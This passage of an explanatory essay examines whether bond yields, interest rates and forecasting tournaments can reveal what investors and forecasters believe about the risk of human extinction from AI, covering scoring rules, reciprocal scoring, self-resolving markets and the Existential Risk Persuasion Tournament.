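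A yearly risk of extinction is part of ρ, and a small risk raises r by about its own size. Suppose lenders would accept 2% a year in a safe world. If they see a 1% chance that humanity dies out within the year, they need 3.03%, because 0.99 × 1.0303 ≈ 1.02. A large risk raises r by more than its own size. With a 50% chance of extinction, lenders who would otherwise accept 0% need 100%.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this model to test whether investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone. They used a published forecast in which the yearly chance of such AI rises from 2% to 4%, giving a total chance of about 63% by 2052. They assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction when it arrived, and growth of 30% a year if it did not. Under these assumptions, the model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected such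 AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. With a 50% chance of such AI within five years, the predicted rate rose by 13 percentage points. They concluded that investors decisively rejected the idea that such AI would arrive within ten years.

Their model also shows how little the interest rate reveals about extinction. When they changed the chance that the AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The higher figure follows from a 63% risk over 30 years, which is 3.3% a year, and 1.028 ÷ 0.967 is 1.063. Growth produces nearly the same rate because it too makes future money less valuable. Ten years of 30% growth would make people almost 14 times as rich, and with σ at 1, as in the model, an extra dollar would then be worth about a fourteenth as much to them. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, extinction and unlimited consumption have exactly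 the same effect on asset prices.

### Whether savers and traders respond

The argument requires that people who expect to die soon save less. The November 2023 version of *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish) reviews evidence on this from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there lived longer, saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

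These results support the mechanism, though they are somewhat at odds with the finding that a fatal diagnosis barely changes non-medical spending. The people in the studies also had specific, credible information about their own lives, whereas estimates of extinction risk are vague and disputed. The evidence on shared dangers is inconsistent. The forum post by Chow and colleagues reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less during the Cold War, while the later paper reports the opposite for a 1990 survey of 431 Americans.

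Even if most savers ignore the danger, a few well-informed traders might correct the price. Chow and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should bet against long-term bonds. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked US bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and a trader who had bet against it would make a large profit. But, as with reselling an extinction contract, this trade pays only if other investors become alarmed in time. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market might never correct itself if extinction came overnight.

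### What a rate of 2.75% allows

The real interest rate has risen since 2022. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought it was still within historical norms and attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He said borrowing to build data centres was probably also pushing rates up.

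If extinction risk accounted for the whole 2.75% rate, the risk would be about 2.7% a year, or a 56% chance that humanity dies out within 30 years. The risk would be zero if impatience and growth explained the entire rate. Even 56% is not a firm upper limit, because other fears lower the rate. People save more when they expect a disaster that will leave them alive but poor, and someone who worries about AI may well fear both poverty and extinction. The rate is still evidence against a widespread belief in imminent extinction, since a 50% risk within five years is about 13% a year, and real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues examined.

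### Yields around AI releases

Studying how interest rates change when news about AI arrives avoids the need to explain their level. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the releases made investors expect more growth or more danger, the formula implies that yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

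Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Changes around the other 13 were small and statistically insignificant. If yields were unrelated to releases, and releases fell on random dates within each year, results as strong as those for all 30 would occur about 4% of the time using a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time using 30 days either side. This is suggestive evidence that AI news affects bonds, and it is stronger for the 17 releases alone.

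It is much less clear what investors had learned. In a simplified model, the average release lowered investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some of each. "Extreme outcome" covers both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. If the releases changed only that probability, the reductions over all 30 add up to 2.93 points, so investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.93%. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

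They showed that a change in the probability of extreme outcomes was not the whole explanation. That probability cancels out of the ratio between the prices of an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same date. At long maturities this ratio rose around the releases, so investors must have changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation. Their fear of extinction may have changed too.

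AI news could also lower yields for other reasons, without making anyone less afraid or less optimistic about growth. AI may enrich wealthy households that save much of what they gain, or it may improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the safer-bonds explanation in the price of insurance against a US default, but could not decide among the explanations.

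Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models that give opposite answers about how AI would affect interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect their share of the income from AI to depend on how wealthy they are when it arrives, and this raises interest rates in advance. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in the later model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may miss those gains or see their wages lose value, so they expect to be poorer even as the economy grows.

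Extinction risk affects real rates more consistently. Chow and colleagues found that it raises them in every class of model they reviewed, including some in which growth has no effect. But measuring that risk from a bond yield would require first subtracting the effect of expected AI-driven growth, which is positive in one of Maresca's two models and negative in the other.

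## Forecasting tournaments that ask about extinction from AI

Participants in a forecasting tournament state probabilities, and the organisers award points or prizes for accuracy once they know what happened. Nobody has to find someone to take the other side of a bet. To encourage honesty, organisers use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so an organiser might pay each forecaster one dollar minus their Brier score.

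A forecaster who believes the probability is p and answers q then expects to receive

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]+(1-p)(1-q^2)$$

The slope of this expression in q is 2(p−q), so the best answer is q = p. If the event is human extinction, however, the forecaster can collect only the second payment. That leaves (1−p)(1−q²), which is highest at q = 0 whatever p is. For someone who believes p is 10%, the expected payments are:

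| Answer q | Ordinary event | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 cents | 90.0 cents |
| 10% | 91.0 cents | 89.1 cents |
| 20% | 90.0 cents | 86.4 cents |
| 50% | 75.0 cents | 67.5 cents |

An honest answer about extinction costs this forecaster 0.9 cents.

In November 2017, the Metaculus user jzima asked *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* The question is still open, and about 1,800 people have answered, with a combined forecast of 1%. The forecast was also 1% in January 2025, when there were 1,285 forecasters, with a range of 0.1% to 8%. Metaculus awards points based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, too, 0 is the best answer for anyone who can collect points only if humanity survives.

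People may answer honestly because they gain so little by lying. Under the Brier payment, answering 1% instead of 0% costs a survivor a hundredth of a cent, and few of today's forecasters will be alive in 2100 to lose even that. Many people also dislike lying. But an incentive this weak won't make people think hard either, and nobody profits by correcting the resulting forecast. On the page for will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), Metaculus lists a 2% forecast that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, which is twice its forecast for extinction from all causes. The two numbers are consistent only if some people are still alive in 2100 in at least half of such disasters, but it is more likely that different people answered the two questions.

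### Rewards that arrive late

Delay can also distort forecasts of events that people survive. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a successful forecaster on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A "yes" could bring points at any time, but a "no" would probably take years, and the forecaster wrote that by then "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". (Foretell was the site that ran the tournament.)

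Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that this gives impatient forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Let F(t) be a forecaster's true probability that an event happens by time t. Let T be the date of the reward, which is the day of the event or, if it never happens, the closing date. Under a version of the Brier score for forecasts of dates, someone who discounts future rewards at rate r does best by reporting

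$$G(t)=F(t)\,\frac{E[e^{-rT}\mid T\le t]}{E[e^{-rT}]}$$

The term e^(−rT) is the present value of a point awarded at T. Rewards that arrive by time t come earlier than the average reward, so the fraction is never below 1, and the forecaster never gains by reporting less than F(t). Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening before the question closes in 20 years, with the chance spread evenly over that time, and discounts future points at 5% a year. Their best report is 16%.

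Extinction distorts forecasts in the opposite direction. The best forecast follows the same formula as the price of a contract on a survivable disaster, ps/(ps + 1 − p). Here p is the forecaster's probability of the event, and s is now how much they care about their score if the event happens, relative to if it does not. Points that come early make s greater than 1 and raise the best forecast, while extinction makes s zero, so the best forecast is also zero.

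Hoga and Lehmann looked for the effect in the records of 202 active Metaculus forecasters. They compared 775 questions with a fixed settlement date, such as elections, with 798 that could settle early only if the event happened. When forecasters gave events a 25% chance, 23.2% of the events in fixed-date questions happened, compared with 17.1% in the others. The gap remained after adjusting for topic and comparing each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on the others.

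The pattern is clear, but impatience may not explain all of it. To produce that gap, forecasters would have to value points from an early "yes" about 17% more than points from a later "no", even though half of the forecasts had horizons of less than 118 days. Forecasters may also expect change sooner than it happens. Hoga and Lehmann found that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions about whether something would *not* happen. This counts against a general habit of saying yes, but it would also result from expecting change too soon.

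Their preferred remedy is to reward everyone on one fixed date, which does not help with extinction.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Organisers can pay people before the outcome if they compare forecasts with each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records.
2. Divide them into two teams that work independently.
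3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other team.
4. Pay each person more, the smaller the squared distance between their prediction and that median.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching another team's forecast can be paid within days. If they expect the other team to look carefully for the truth, they should do the same, because two careful searches are likely to reach similar answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, a choice people make without communicating because each expects the others to make it.

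Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could also settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once they all give the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs, so any of the three answers can be stable. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer.

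Reciprocal scoring can also make people ignore what only they know. If Anna has read an important article in a language that few people understand, she should leave it out of her forecast unless she expects the other team to find it. Karger and colleagues would therefore use large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This works for information that people could find by searching, but not for information such as unpublished test results inside an AI company.

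In June 2021 they tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast temperatures, oil prices, Covid cases and other quantities for the end of the month. One group competed for $100 prizes based on Brier scores. A second group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

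On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which covered the full range of values people thought possible, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61), and this difference was statistically significant.

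This experiment is good evidence that people work about as hard to match an expert panel's forecasts as to predict what will happen. But the panel's members were also competing for prizes based on their Brier scores, so they had a reason to forecast June's oil price accurately. Neither the panel nor the people trying to match it would have that reason to be accurate on a question about extinction.

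### A later forecaster in place of the outcome

Another approach is to score early forecasters against someone who has seen more evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, set out a version of the market that ends at a random time. Forecasters arrive one by one, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The final forecast, which I'll call z in the formula below, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the estimate from a to b receives

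$$z\ln\frac{b}{a}+(1-z)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

Suppose somebody raises the estimate of extinction risk from 2% to 5%. They gain 0.026 points if the final forecast is 6% and lose 0.012 if it is 2%. People who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, so a group cannot profit by agreeing on an answer that takes no effort.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because they might otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster, who sees their answers and would have little later evidence to correct them. Earlier forecasters can expect the final forecaster to have enough independent evidence for the final forecast to substitute for the truth.

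Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy if forecasters are rational and risk-neutral and start from a common prior. Each piece of private evidence must also lead to a different probability, so that others can infer what a forecaster knew from the forecast. The pieces of evidence must be independent of each other given the outcome.

Forecasters of extinction are unlikely to meet these conditions. Many have read the same books and arguments, so 50 forecasts may contain far fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence. They also had different views of how plausible extinction was before they looked at any evidence. A pessimist who expects an optimist to make the market's final forecast has a reason to report a lower probability of extinction than they believe.

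### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main trial of reciprocal scoring on extinction took place from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular risks. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, where they exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. Participants could win prizes for good arguments.

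On questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those predictions determined their reciprocal score. In the original procedure, the prediction of the other team's median is itself the forecast. Separating the two removed the temptation for participants to move their own probability towards everyone else's, but it also meant they were not directly rewarded for making that probability accurate.

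The AI question counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The median answers were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters with the top fifth of reciprocal scores (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts with the top fifth of reciprocal scores (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

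People who were better at predicting others' answers tended to think extinction less likely. If the same skill helps with predicting the distant future, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar and the institute note that superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, and their higher scores may reflect only that.

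Differences this small are also hard to measure. Even if organisers could score extinction like any other event, someone who believed 3% and answered 0.38% would expect to lose only 0.07 cents of a dollar under the Brier payment. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed this out, and an institute employee replied that superforecasters and experts were probably less susceptible to this effect. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

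### Why the two groups did not converge

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence for their existing views because events were unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

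Participants gave more ordinary explanations in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said replies from teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another thought written comments were a poor way to settle complicated disagreements and had wanted to arrange calls. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

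People who had spent months on the same questions still differed by a factor of eight. Whatever the reason, this is a problem for both methods of scoring forecasts without an outcome. Reciprocal scoring relies on the expectation that careful people will reach similar answers, and the self-resolving market relies on a common prior.

### Errors that everyone shares

Agreement would not have proved either group right. If both teams in a reciprocal tournament put extinction at 0.4% when the evidence supports 5%, everyone gets an excellent score. A dissenter who believes 5% but knows the other team's views gets the best score by answering 0.4% too.

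Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so participants have no reason to expect a biased answer from the other team. This reply addresses biases that forecasters might suspect in each other, but not a mistake that nobody has noticed. Their mathematical model excludes shared errors by assumption, because each forecaster in it receives independent evidence that is correct on average.

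Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) are more cautious about reciprocal scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They call it a "silver-standard" measure and would trust it only where it shows practical benefits, such as predicting results that can be checked. They propose pairing each question about the world with one about other people's forecasts, so that organisers can eventually compare the two kinds of score.

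According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all short-term, now have known answers, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Someone who expected this would have done well under the Brier score, but under reciprocal scoring they would have scored higher by predicting the superforecasters' answer of 2.3% than by giving their own forecast.

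The experts' better results on AI are a modest reason to take their view of it more seriously, but the four measures all concern one fast-moving technology, so they are not independent tests. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their forecasts of extinction, so we cannot use track records to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

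### Near-term questions that would change minds

Organisers can instead look for questions that will settle within a few years and whose answers would change what people believe about extinction. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction from AI at 10% and sees a 20% chance that a certain event happens by 2030. They would raise their estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it did not. The expected size of the change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Another event might have a 50% chance of happening but change the estimate only to 11% or 9%. The expected change is then 1 point, so that event is much less useful to ask about.

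The conditional trees method uses interviews to find questions whose answers would greatly change a forecast. In a 2024 trial, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would affect their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. By the researchers' measure, the average question settling in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

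That is a large improvement, but over a low standard, since popular questions need not concern extinction. The result also depends on what eight people expected to believe later, and others may see different events as warnings. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

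Even a very important event may leave superforecasters and AI experts far apart. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. News of its arrival would therefore have widened the gap between the two groups from about 2 percentage points to 5.

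An organiser can use a proper scoring rule for the near-term event and pay everyone in 2030, which also avoids the bias from early rewards. In the example above, the organiser could check whether the forecaster moves to 30% if the event happens. But no payment can depend on whether the forecaster is right about how often such an event leads to extinction, as with a market in near misses.
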